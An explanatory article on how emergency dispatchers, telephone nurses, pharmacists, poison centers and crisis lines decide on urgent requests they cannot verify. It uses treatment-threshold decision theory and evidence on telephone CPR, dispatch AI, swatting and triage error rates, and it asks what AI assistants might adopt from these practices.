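# How dispatchers, pharmacists and poison centers handle urgent requests they cannot verify, and what AI assistants can adopt

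## The problem of an urgent request that cannot be checked

Emergency dispatchers, telephone nurses, pharmacists, poison centers and crisis lines all answer urgent requests from strangers. These requests are often unverifiable, meaning that the person answering has to decide what to do before they can check whether the stranger's account is true.

A man dials 911 and tells the dispatcher that someone has collapsed on the sidewalk and is not breathing. The dispatcher cannot see the sidewalk and must either send an ambulance now, on the man's word, or send one later.

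A traveler walks into a pharmacy far from home on a Saturday evening. She says that she has type 1 diabetes, that her insulin has run out, and that her doctor's office is closed until Monday. If that is true, she could be dangerously ill before the office opens.

A stranger phones a poison center, asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and says nobody has taken any. He may be a cautious patient, a parent deciding where to keep the bottle, or someone thinking of killing himself, and the question would sound the same in each case.

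### Who answers

Emergency dispatchers take 911 calls, work out what has happened and where, send police, firefighters or an ambulance, and often talk the caller through first aid in the meantime. About 105,600 people in the United States held the job in 2025, most of them in local government, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Safety Telecommunicators*. They typically start with a high school diploma and learn on the job.

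Nurse lines help callers decide how much care a symptom needs, from an ambulance to a night's rest at home. The staff are typically registered nurses with several years of experience who follow published protocols. They must rely on the caller's answers because they cannot see, smell or touch the patient (Rausch, *Telephone triage nursing*).

Pharmacists check prescriptions for errors and dangerous drug combinations, dispense the medicines, and advise customers on how to take them. They have a pharmacy degree and a license that a regulator can revoke.

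Poison centers advise the public and hospital staff on swallowed medicines, chemicals, bites and stings. The 53 US centers handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers' *News & Alerts* (2026). Nurses, pharmacists, physicians and toxicologists staff them. According to the Washington Poison Center's *Our Team* page, its certified specialists have trained for a year at a poison center, helped at least 2,000 callers and passed an exam.

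Crisis line counselors talk by phone, text or chat with people who are suicidal or in other distress, and can call emergency services if a life is in immediate danger. In the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centers staffed by crisis counselors (Government Accountability Office, *Suicide Prevention*, 2026). It received more than 8 million contacts in 2025, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees it.

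Responders differ in how much they know about the person asking for help. A pharmacist has the customer at the counter. The only information a 988 counselor sees about who or where someone is comes from a phone number or, in a chat, an IP address, according to SAMHSA's *988 Frequently Asked Questions*. Dispatchers can usually learn more about location, but they rate a call's urgency entirely on what the caller tells them, according to the medical reference StatPearls. That caller may be a driver who glimpsed somebody on the ground while passing.

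### Two errors and a threshold

Anyone deciding how to handle an urgent request they cannot verify can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a response to an emergency that is not real or not serious. A missed emergency is a real one that the service turns away, answers late or rates as less serious than it is. *Treatment Decisions* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2022) describes the same two errors in medicine. Without a diagnostic test, a doctor may treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one.

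Services that rank calls by urgency, rather than just accepting or refusing them, can make two kinds of error. Overtriage means rating a case as more urgent than it proves to be, and undertriage means rating it as less urgent. For 911 centers, Transform911's *Emergency Communications Center Operations* describes these errors as sending a responder who wasn't needed or underestimating how urgent and risky the event was. Researchers measure how often each error occurs by comparing the first rating with what clinicians later find.

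Both terms describe the outcome, not the quality of the decision. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance to a man who turns out to be asleep has responded to a false alarm but may still have made a good decision. With the same information, a service can reduce one error only by making more of the other. If it requires more convincing reports before sending an ambulance, it will send fewer unnecessarily but fail to reach more people who need one.

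Medical decision theory has a rule for where to strike that trade. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975, for a doctor who must treat or withhold treatment with no further test to hand. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed emergency. Responding does damage only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Refusing does damage only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Responding is the better choice when

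*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

and, collecting the terms in *p*, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with *B* in place of *M* and *H* in place of *F*. This version makes it easier to see that *M* counts only the harm a response would have prevented. If an ambulance could do nothing for the person on the sidewalk, *M* is close to zero, however terrible the event.

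An example with invented numbers shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 99. The threshold for responding is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If only 2% of 1,000 callers are telling the truth, sending help to everyone produces 980 false alarms and 980 units of harm. Sending help to no one produces 20 missed emergencies and 1,980 units of harm. The service should therefore respond to every call, even though 49 out of 50 will be false alarms.

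Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that each error does 50 units of harm. The threshold is then 50/(50 + 50), or 50%, so the answerer needs to think the claim is more likely true than false.

Real decisions seem to fall at different points along this range. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which kills quickly and may be treated even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where clinicians want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* prefers the broader term "decision threshold" to include choices other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is close to what a dispatcher or a telephone nurse does.

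The reported collapse belongs near the 1% end. The question about the painkiller is harder to place because the claim to assess is that the caller's purpose is harmless, and a false alarm would mean giving useful information to someone who intends harm. Poison centers recorded 285,736 information requests in 2024, which Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, define as requests in which no person or animal has had contact with a poison. Because no one is in danger yet, *M* may be modest while *F* includes a possible death, so the threshold could be well above half. A high threshold alone is no reason to refuse, because *p* will still exceed it if nearly everyone who asks has an ordinary reason.

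Nobody can look up *F* and *M* in a table, but a service only needs to settle their ratio, which is how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. People will settle on different ratios. Djulbegovic and colleagues object that the original model left the decision-maker's values implicit, and they add a weight for how much that person minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease.

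The evidence that people actually decide this way is thin. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians, written cases of a possible blood clot in the lung and a possible relapse of leukemia. More chose treatment when its benefits were larger relative to its harms, as the rule predicts. A model that added regret and gut reaction to the calculation fitted the answers better than the calculation alone. The test was lenient, though, because the instructions told participants the probability above which treatment was justified.

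### When the costs and the odds move

Many responses endanger people who never called, but the simplest version of the rule assumes that a false alarm only wastes effort. Ambulances sometimes crash while running with lights and sirens, and StatPearls cites this risk to crews and the public as one reason to reserve them for calls that seem truly urgent. An ambulance sent to an imaginary collapse is also unavailable for a real one. In swatting, a caller deliberately endangers a victim by reporting an invented violent crime to send armed police to the victim's home.

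All of this belongs in *F*. If it raises *F* from 1 to 11 while *M* stays at 99 (these numbers are also invented), the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A service can lower the threshold by choosing a milder response. An ambulance that drives without sirens puts fewer bystanders at risk but arrives later. A pharmacist who gives the traveler only enough insulin to last until Monday removes most of *M* and loses little if her story is false.

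The other complication is that the policy for handling requests can change *p*. Pauker and Kassirer could treat the probability of disease as a fact about the patient, because a clinic's prescribing policy does not change how common an infection is. But some people will make false claims if they learn that false claims work.

Rearranging the rule shows that responding to everyone makes sense as long as there are fewer than *M*/*F* false claims for each true one. If a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that limit is 99 false claims. If they are equally harmful, it is one. Suppose a service where a missed emergency is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so that the threshold for *p* is 10%. Each week 100 genuine callers and 100 false ones get in touch, so *p* is 50% and responding to everyone is clearly right. Word then gets around, and the number of false callers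 grows to 1,900. Now *p* is 5%, and responding to everyone does more harm than good. But if the service tightens up, the 100 genuine callers lose out, even though their need for help hasn't changed.

Publicity can also make a service's questions less useful for telling genuine callers from false ones. If 90% of genuine callers and only 10% of false callers mention a certain detail, hearing it multiplies the odds of a true claim by nine. Once false callers learn to mention it as often as genuine callers do, hearing it no longer changes the odds.

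The number of false claims a generous rule attracts depends largely on what it gives away. Most people who are not ill have little use for an ambulance, but opioid tablets can be sold on the street. A low threshold is therefore much safer when the response is worth having only to someone who really needs it than when anyone might want it.

### Checking beforehand and answering for it afterwards

The obvious solution is to check before acting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which Pauker and Kassirer published five years after their first paper, adds a third option to treating and withholding treatment, which is to test before deciding. This creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the test is worth its risks and errors.

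The main drawback of checking an urgent request is usually delay. Suppose a check is always right and its only drawback is the harm, *D*, that waiting does to a genuine caller. The expected harm is then *p* × *D* from checking and (1 − *p*) × *F* from responding at once, so the service should skip the check whenever *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *D*). This is the earlier formula with *D* in place of *M*. For someone who is not breathing, a few minutes' delay may do almost as much harm as a refusal. *D* is then nearly as large as *M*, and even a perfect check is hardly ever worth waiting for. If a pharmacist can reach a prescriber in ten minutes and the patient can comfortably wait an hour, *D* is tiny and the pharmacist should nearly always call. The hard cases are those where the check would take too long or does not exist.

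The remaining option is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision afterwards and can be penalized for it. Unlike a check, it gives the answerer no information about whether a particular caller's claim is true. If it works, it discourages false claims in general, which raises *p* for all callers, and gives the answerer a reason to take care. It also takes no time during the call.

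Both callers and dispatchers can be held accountable for their part in a call. Transform911 reports that several US states have introduced or passed laws that create or increase penalties for false 911 calls, including calls meant to harass people because of their race. Dispatchers leave a record of each incident, and two professional associations recommend that centers review at least 2% of calls, picked at random. Patients or their families may also sue over a dispatch error.

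Unlike checks, penalties come too late for whoever the mistake has already hurt. They also work only if the caller can be identified, and they will hardly deter someone who intends to die by suicide within hours. Penalties for the person answering the request risk being lopsided. Djulbegovic and colleagues distinguish the regret of failing to help from the regret of doing needless harm, and an institution can weight the two very unevenly. A dispatcher who expects to be sued for every missed emergency, but to hear nothing about ambulances sent needlessly, will act as if *M* were larger than it is. A pharmacist whose regulator punishes only improper dispensing has the opposite incentive.

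People now also bring all three of the opening requests to AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots built on language models and open to the public. A user may type that someone has collapsed and ask what to do, say that the insulin is gone and the pharmacy is shut, or ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The assistant must weigh the same two errors, usually with only the typed words as evidence. It is less clear what should count as *F* and *M* when the response is mainly information, what could replace a callback or a license, and how quickly *p* falls when the same rule applies to millions of people who can share what they learn. Dispatchers, nurses, pharmacists, poison specialists and crisis counselors have each developed practices for requests they cannot check, and the question is which of these an AI assistant could adopt.

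## Emergency dispatch that treats every call as real

Emergency dispatchers treat a call as genuine until shown otherwise, and if they are unsure, they send help. The Massachusetts State 911 Department's *Wireless 9-1-1 Call Handling Protocol* (2019) tells staff to treat every 911 call as a legitimate emergency until they have completed the protocol's checks, although accidental calls from mobile phones are common. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, describes the profession's old rule, "when in doubt, send them out," as still valid.

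Under the Massachusetts rule, a caller's word is enough to start a response but not to stop one. If the person who answers a callback says the call was a mistake, the dispatcher may drop the matter only after judging from everything else about the call that there is no emergency. Someone with a violent partner in the room might also say the call was a mistake.

Dispatchers can trust callers partly because they make only the first decision. If a caller mistakes a man asleep on a bench for an unconscious one, the ambulance crew will discover the error within a minute of arriving. If the dispatcher wrongly refuses to send a crew, nobody goes to look, and the error won't be discovered unless somebody calls again.

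### How a structured medical call works

Some centers only take the address and send an ambulance. The profession has focused mostly on a fuller service, which *Emergency Medical Dispatch Programs* (San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office, 2024) defines as standardized triage combined with medically approved instructions for the caller.

Dispatchers ask for the address first, then a callback number. In Massachusetts, the greeting itself asks where the emergency is, so that dispatchers can still send a crew if the call drops within seconds.

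The dispatcher then asks for the chief complaint, the main thing that is wrong. Many centers use scripts written by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which words the question as "Okay, tell me exactly what happened" (Fraizer, 2016, *Today's Phone Hoaxes Can Be Deadly Serious*). The dispatcher also asks early whether the patient is awake and breathing. If the answers suggest that the patient's heart has stopped, the ambulance leaves at once and most of the remaining questions can wait.

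Otherwise, the dispatcher reads the set of key questions for the reported complaint, word for word. If the caller reports a fall, for example, the dispatcher asks how far the person fell and whether they are bleeding badly.

The answers lead to a response code, and the center's own plan sets the vehicles and crew for each code. San Diego County requires the plan to state what kind of vehicle goes, who is on board and whether it uses lights and sirens. The center's medical director, a physician, reviews and approves the guidelines. The plan must also say how dispatchers change the code if they learn something new while the crew is on its way.

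Finally the dispatcher gives pre-arrival instructions, the scripted first aid that a caller can carry out before the crew gets there.

The dispatcher follows this sequence without rating the caller's honesty, and sorts calls by what would be wrong with the patient if the answers were true. A caller who exaggerates therefore gets a faster ambulance than one who describes the same symptoms honestly, which is an accepted drawback of the system.

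### Why the scripts discourage improvised questions

Dispatchers know some repeat callers by first name and call them "frequent flyers." IAED Journal's *Frequent Flyers* argues that following the script matters most with these callers, whom dispatchers may be tempted to question harder or send less help. Under what the article calls De Luca's Law, dispatchers may add a question of their own only if it enhances the written ones and does not replace them.

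The article's main example is a 69-year-old man who fell seriously ill in January 2020 and had a history of refusing treatment. After the first call, on January 9, two firefighters and a police officer came to his home, but he would not go to the hospital. More calls followed, and on January 12 a neighbor told a dispatcher that the man had had a stroke, and gave the address. The dispatcher spent nearly eight minutes explaining that nobody could force help on a man who didn't want it, and she sent no one. The next day a neighbor called to report that the man was dead. The center later fired the dispatcher.

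The article presents this as a dispatcher who doubted a familiar caller, but her quoted replies suggest a slightly different mistake. She assumed that a crew would be useless because the man would refuse again, though she did not dispute the stroke. Under the threshold rule, she had set *M* close to zero. But a stroke can leave a patient unable to understand or refuse anything, and only someone at his side could have found out whether it had. We don't know whether an ambulance that day would have saved him.

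The argument for ignoring a caller's history is that dispatchers use it badly under pressure. After nine false alarms from one address, a dispatcher may feel that the tenth call is false too, although someone who calls often may well be sicker than average. A fixed script keeps that feeling out of the decision, but it also leaves out real evidence, so dispatchers will send some ambulances unnecessarily. Scripts also make calls easier to review. San Diego County requires centers to review random calls from each dispatcher for compliance with their standards, which would be hard if every dispatcher asked different questions.

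The profession has more confidence in standard scripts than the research justifies. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence for national guideline writers, strongly recommends that centers use a standard algorithm or criteria to recognize cardiac arrest. But in *Basic Life Support*, Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025) rate the certainty of the supporting evidence as "very low".

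### CPR by telephone

The case for trusting the caller is strongest in cardiac arrest. The patient's heart has stopped pumping, and chest compressions keep some blood moving until a crew arrives with a defibrillator. Compressions are the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR.

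Dispatchers therefore decide by asking whether the patient is conscious and whether the patient is breathing normally. If both answers are no, the caller should start compressions. The American Heart Association (2025) reaffirmed this test, known as "No-No-Go," in its guidelines.

Dispatchers ask whether the patient is breathing "normally" because people in cardiac arrest often gasp for a while. A caller asked only "Is he breathing?" may see the gasping and say yes. Asking about normal breathing identifies more of these patients, but it also flags people who have fainted, had a seizure or taken too much of a drug.

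Guidance from CARES (2013), a US cardiac arrest registry, tells dispatchers to say "We need to start CPR – I will help you" and never to ask whether the caller is willing, because that makes it too easy to say no.

Under this approach, bystanders will sometimes give chest compressions to someone whose heart is beating. White and colleagues (2010), in *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, measured how often this happened in King County, Washington, and how it affected the patients. Between June 2004 and January 2007, dispatchers there began CPR instructions for 1,700 adults. Of these, 938 (55%) were in cardiac arrest and 762 (45%) were not, a high share of false alarms compared with most medical tests.

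Only 313 of the 762 received compressions. The researchers obtained complete outcomes for 247 of them, using recordings, ambulance and hospital records and a telephone survey. Twenty-nine (12%) had discomfort. Six (2%) had injuries that the compressions had likely or possibly caused, five of them fractures, and none had damage to an internal organ.

CARES cites these results and advises dispatchers to assure callers that they won't hurt the patient. This slightly overstates the evidence, since about one in 50 patients was hurt, but it is a reasonable thing to tell a frightened person who has seconds to decide.

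Later studies had similar results. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, pooled five observational studies of 1,031 people, including the King County patients. They counted nine people (under 1%) with injuries or complications, and no deaths that the original researchers attributed to compressions. The true rate could be higher because the review kept patients with missing outcomes in its denominator, and people who never went to a hospital may have had unrecorded cracked ribs. Some patients may also have been in arrest when compressions began and recovered before the crew arrived. Williamson and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

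They also note that 30–45% of people who receive CPR while in cardiac arrest are injured. The rate is much lower among patients who weren't in arrest, probably partly because compressions stopped early, in most cases within five minutes. A patient who doesn't need CPR may well groan or move, and then the caller stops.

Evidence that telephone CPR saves lives is encouraging but indirect. Bentley Bobrow and colleagues studied 2,334 cardiac arrests in Arizona before and after dispatch centers trained their call-takers to give CPR instructions. According to HealthDay (2016), the share of patients who received telephone CPR rose from 43.5% to 52.8%, and time to first compression fell from 256 to 212 seconds. Survival rose from 9.1% to 12.0%, and survival in good condition rose from 5.6% to 8.3%.

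NEJM Journal Watch describes this as a before-and-after study of a bundle of changes at two regional centers. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in care could account for some of the gain in survival. The gain also looks large for a program that brought telephone CPR to only about nine more patients in every hundred, although patients who would have received it anyway may have benefited from faster and better instructions.

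Even so, a very low threshold is justified under a wide range of assumptions. Suppose that compressions save three in every 100 people who are in arrest, roughly the Arizona gain, and injure two in every 100 who are not, and that a death is as bad as 100 such injuries, which is an invented weighting. Then *F* is 0.02 and *M* is 0.03 × 100, or 3, so the threshold is 0.02/3.02, or about 0.7%. If a death were as bad as ten injuries, the threshold would be about 6%. In King County, 55% of the people for whom dispatchers began instructions were in arrest, so dispatchers could have been much less selective and still done more good than harm.

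Guideline writers have reached much the same conclusion. Bray and colleagues suggest that centers look for ways to miss fewer cardiac arrests, and Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* state that nothing does more harm than failing to act when someone needs CPR. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines now advise dispatchers to tell callers to give adults compressions alone but to add rescue breaths for children. Strong evidence is scarce throughout this field, and only 11 of the association's 760 recommendations rest on its highest grade of evidence.

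The weak point now may be getting callers to act. Even where telephone CPR is well established, up to a third of callers who receive instructions do not carry them out, according to *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*

### Software that listens to the call

If the main danger is missing a cardiac arrest, software that doesn't get tired or distracted should help. The best test so far is a randomized trial that Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a set level, the system showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of the calls and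 suppressed it in the other half.

The alerts made no clear difference. Among the 654 confirmed arrests analyzed, dispatchers recognized 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a gap that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest either way. The alerts may still have a small benefit, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and dispatchers already recognized nine in ten arrests without the alert, which left little room for that much improvement.

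Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But it also raised many more false alarms. When it flagged an arrest, it was right 17.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for dispatchers.

Dispatchers who see more than four false alerts for every true one may learn to discount them, as they do frequent callers. The trial cannot confirm that explanation, but Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that a sensitive model was not enough. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged.

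Blomberg and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. They would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens (an increase of 2.7%), or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. Under the rule "when in doubt, send them out", that tradeoff is probably worth making, at least in a city with ambulances to spare. The dispatchers work under a version of that rule, but in effect they chose not to make the tradeoff.

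Progress in live dispatch rooms has been slow since then. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 review, found only three studies on recognizing cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, report growing interest in large language models but call for prospective, real-world evaluation before centers adopt such systems routinely.

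Some newer systems give the instructions themselves. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent that researchers built from dispatcher training materials and published in 2026. They compared it with human dispatchers on recordings of 12 real 911 calls. ChatCPR met 100% of the basic items on a CPR checklist, compared with 85% for the dispatchers. On more advanced items, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, ChatCPR met 99% and the dispatchers met 63%.

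Those large gaps suggest that software can follow a CPR script more completely than a stressed person can. But no bystander acted on ChatCPR's instructions during those calls. Complete instructions may not be the fastest way to get a panicking caller to start chest compressions, and only a trial with live callers could show whether they are.

Some US centers have also begun using AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines. The agents take reports of noise, lost property and parking disputes, and pass urgent calls to a person. The main risk is a missed emergency, since some people with chest pain will call the non-emergency number because they don't want to make a fuss.

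### Swatting

The hardest objection to treating every call as real is swatting, because the caller wants the response itself to do the harm.

In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles called Wichita, Kansas, said he had shot his father and was holding other relatives at gunpoint, and gave a stranger's address. Police surrounded the house. Andrew Finch, who lived there and knew nothing about the call, came to the front door, and an officer shot and killed him. The hoax grew out of a quarrel between online video game players that did not involve Finch.

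Schools and universities have since become frequent targets. Waves of false reports of gunmen hit schools in many states in 2022 and 2023. Another wave hit universities, including Villanova University and the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, in late August 2025 as students arrived for the fall term. Contact Center Pipeline notes that copycat attacks often follow a widely reported incident, and predicts that synthetic voices and faked images will make false calls more convincing.

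Structured questions do little to catch a prepared liar. Fraizer reported in 2016 that the IAED had no specific protocol for swatting, because it designs its scripts to get good information from callers who are trying to give it. Matthew Weigman, who went to federal prison in 2009 for a conspiracy that included dozens of swatting incidents, could imitate voices and sound urgent about an invented crisis for an entire call. The IAED holds that dispatchers may reasonably set priorities by what callers tell them, and that a dispatcher who follows protocol is not at fault if the caller lied.

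Centers have instead learned to look for signs of a hoax beyond the caller's story. Fraizer's experts advise call-takers to keep the caller talking, listen for background noise that doesn't fit, and tell the responding officers what seemed wrong. A call that arrives on an ordinary ten-digit number is also suspicious. Dialing 911 normally connects people to a nearby center, so a distant hoaxer has to reach it another way, as the Wichita caller did through city hall.

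Another warning sign is a dramatic event that only one person reports. This is stronger evidence of a hoax in a busy place than in a private one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second call comes within five minutes for 95% of real shootings on a busy campus and 10% of hoaxes. Five minutes without a second call then divides the odds that the report is true by 18 (0.90/0.05). In a private house, where a real hostage-taking may have no other witnesses, the lack of a second call is almost no evidence of a hoax. This sign is also less useful for detecting organized hoaxers, who can place several calls, and five minutes is a long time to wait during a real shooting.

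Most changes to procedure add information without holding back the response. Since 2018, Seattle has let residents who fear swatting register their address so that dispatchers can warn responding officers. Contact Center Pipeline recommends training to spot abuse, clearer protocols and better tools for verifying a caller's location, but keeps the rule that a possible emergency gets a response.

### Why the same trust is riskier with armed police

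Dispatchers rely on the caller's word in the same way whether the report is of a cardiac arrest or a gunman. If the report is false, acting on it may leave someone with a sore chest from CPR in the first case but may lead to a death in the second, so *F* is far larger for the gunman report. But *M* is large for both. If police wait for proof of a real school shooting, more children may die before they arrive.

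Sending armed officers to an unverified call can be right even when *F* is large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 armed responses to hoaxes kills an innocent person, and one in ten fast responses to real attacks saves a life. The threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, so sending officers is right as long as there are fewer than about 100 hoaxes for each real attack.

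Hoaxes can exceed that limit because a promise to believe every report gives swatters what they need, whereas hardly anyone gains by inventing a cardiac arrest. A wave of campus hoaxes might produce 200 false reports for each true one, which would put *p* at about 0.5%, below the threshold.

Unneeded CPR is also easier to recognize than a swatting call. A bystander who starts compressions on someone who has merely fainted can feel the person respond, and the patient can push them away. The victim of a swatting call usually doesn't know about the call. Officers arrive expecting a killer, so they may take innocent behavior, such as a man opening his door and moving his hands, as confirmation of the false story.

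This suggests that dispatchers can send officers on the caller's word alone, while officers give that word very little weight in deciding whether to use force. Suppose that taking cover and looking for signs of violence before acting reduces the chance that officers kill someone in a hoax from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If looking takes little time in a real attack, the chance that a call is real needed to justify sending officers falls from about 1% to 0.1%, so dispatchers could go on believing nearly every caller.

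Ambulance crews already drive to an address on a caller's word that a heart has stopped, but they check the patient themselves before using a defibrillator. Checking is harder and more dangerous for police, because a real gunman may shoot while they do it. It also depends on the dispatcher passing on any doubts about the call, because officers who hear only the caller's story have less reason to question it.

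## Telephone triage that accepts unnecessary referrals

Nurse lines and trauma systems plan to rate many people as more urgent than they are, and they accept the unnecessary referrals so that they miss few emergencies. A needless hospital visit wastes the caller's evening and some of the hospital's time, but a heart attack or a case of meningitis may go untreated if a nurse wrongly tells the caller to stay at home.

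The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) makes the same argument about where ambulance crews should take injured patients. It gives priority to reducing undertriage, because a delay in proper treatment can kill. Overtriage does the patient little medical harm and mainly burdens the larger hospitals. In a disaster with many casualties, however, overtriage can also kill, because people with minor injuries take up staff and beds that others need. *F* in the threshold rule therefore rises as the hospital fills up.

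### How a nurse-line protocol works

*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* describes how Dutch nurses first check the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and neurological state, and send an ambulance at once if the patient's life is in direct danger. Otherwise the nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and asks its questions in a fixed order. Software then assigns an urgency level, which sets how soon the patient should get help. The second-highest level means an ambulance within 15 minutes, and the fourth means seeing a doctor within three hours.

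If a caller has several symptoms, nurses at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota start with the most urgent one, according to *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation*.

In a typical protocol, the questions run from the most dangerous possibility to the least, and the first "yes" determines the level of care. In a simplified version for headaches, the first question might be whether the pain came on suddenly and is the worst the caller has ever had, the next whether there is a fever with a stiff neck, and a later one whether the headache has lasted several days. A "yes" to the first question means emergency care. Callers are told to stay at home only if they answer "no" to all the more urgent questions.

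This design produces overtriage even if every question is good. Suppose a protocol has ten questions about danger signs, and a caller with a harmless problem has a 3% chance of answering "yes" to each by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, 26% of these callers (1 − 0.97¹⁰) will say "yes" at least once and get an urgent referral. In return, a caller with a real emergency has several chances to mention something that reveals it.

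Nurse lines commonly let nurses raise a call's urgency level on their own judgment but expect a reason, or a second opinion, before they lower it. Dutch nurses, however, can change it in either direction, often after asking the supervising doctor, and the software doesn't require them to record why. *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan* reports 71,389 calls to Tokyo's nurse line that the protocol put in its most urgent category. Nurses lowered 19,939 of them (28%). They raised only 1,547 calls into that category, and a consulting physician agreed to most of those changes. A protocol that errs toward urgency gives nurses more calls to downgrade, but each downgrade removes some of the safety margin.

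### Targets for overtriage and undertriage

In 2014, the American College of Surgeons set a goal of less than 5% undertriage and described overtriage of 25–35% as acceptable. It had earlier tolerated overtriage of up to 50%, according to Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017) in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*. They found no study that validated either range.

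The edition now in force, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), requires trauma centers to review their overtriage and undertriage rates but gives no target alongside that requirement. On its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* page, the American College of Surgeons tells centers to use this edition independently of earlier ones, so the 2014 figures are no longer a condition of approval, though researchers still use them as a benchmark. The College released another edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

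Those numbers are hard to interpret without their denominators. The 2014 edition calculates both rates from a table, called the matrix, that sorts patients by how severe their injuries proved to be and whether the hospital called its full trauma team. A case usually counts as severe if the patient's Injury Severity Score, which combines their worst injuries into one number, is 16 or more.

*A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team criteria in Sweden* gives enough figures to complete the table for 1,187 patients treated under the country's older criteria.

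| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team called | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| Full team not called | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| Total | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

Overtriage is the share of full-team calls that were unnecessary, which is 107/150, or 71%. For undertriage, the matrix divides the 50 missed patients by everyone for whom the hospital did not call the full team, which gives 50/1,037, or 4.8%, and just meets the 2014 goal. But *Calculating trauma triage precision* divides missed patients by all the severely injured, which makes undertriage in the Swedish table 50/93, or 54%.

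Both figures are correct. The 4.8% is the share of patients without the full team who were severely injured, and the 54% is the share of severely injured patients who didn't get the full team, which is closer to what most people would mean by a missed emergency. The matrix rate also falls when more people with trivial injuries turn up. If the hospitals had seen another 1,000 patients with sprained ankles and correctly not called the team, the rate would have been 2.5% (50/2,037), even though the same 50 severely injured patients would still not have got the full team.

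Researchers confuse the two measures. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* reports undertriage of 15–85% in seven studies, none of which met the 5% goal. But it divides by all severely injured patients, which makes the goal much harder for these hospitals to meet than it is under the matrix.

The severity score is a doubtful measure of who needed the team, because staff can calculate it only after they have diagnosed every injury. Davis and colleagues applied the matrix to 7,031 patients at a trauma center in Fresno, California, and got 45% overtriage and 24% undertriage, although staff had followed the College's criteria for calling the team 99% of the time. Of the patients classified as overtriaged, 13% died, compared with 4% of those classified as undertriaged. Most of the overtriaged patients who died had arrived dead or dying,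 and the matrix counted their calls as unnecessary because doctors had not been able to fully diagnose their injuries.

### Error rates on real and simulated calls

A systematic review of telephone triage outside office hours, summarized in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, found that triage was safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with highly urgent problems. In studies where callers faked high-risk symptoms for the research, triage was safe only 46% of the time.

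The 97% is high mainly because most callers are not in danger. If five in every 100 callers have an emergency and the line misses half of them, 97.5% of its calls are still safe. The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to explain, since both figures concern urgent problems. Researchers may write test cases that are harder than the average emergency. Studies of real calls may also overlook some errors, because a patient who was wrongly told to wait and then recovered may not appear in later medical records.

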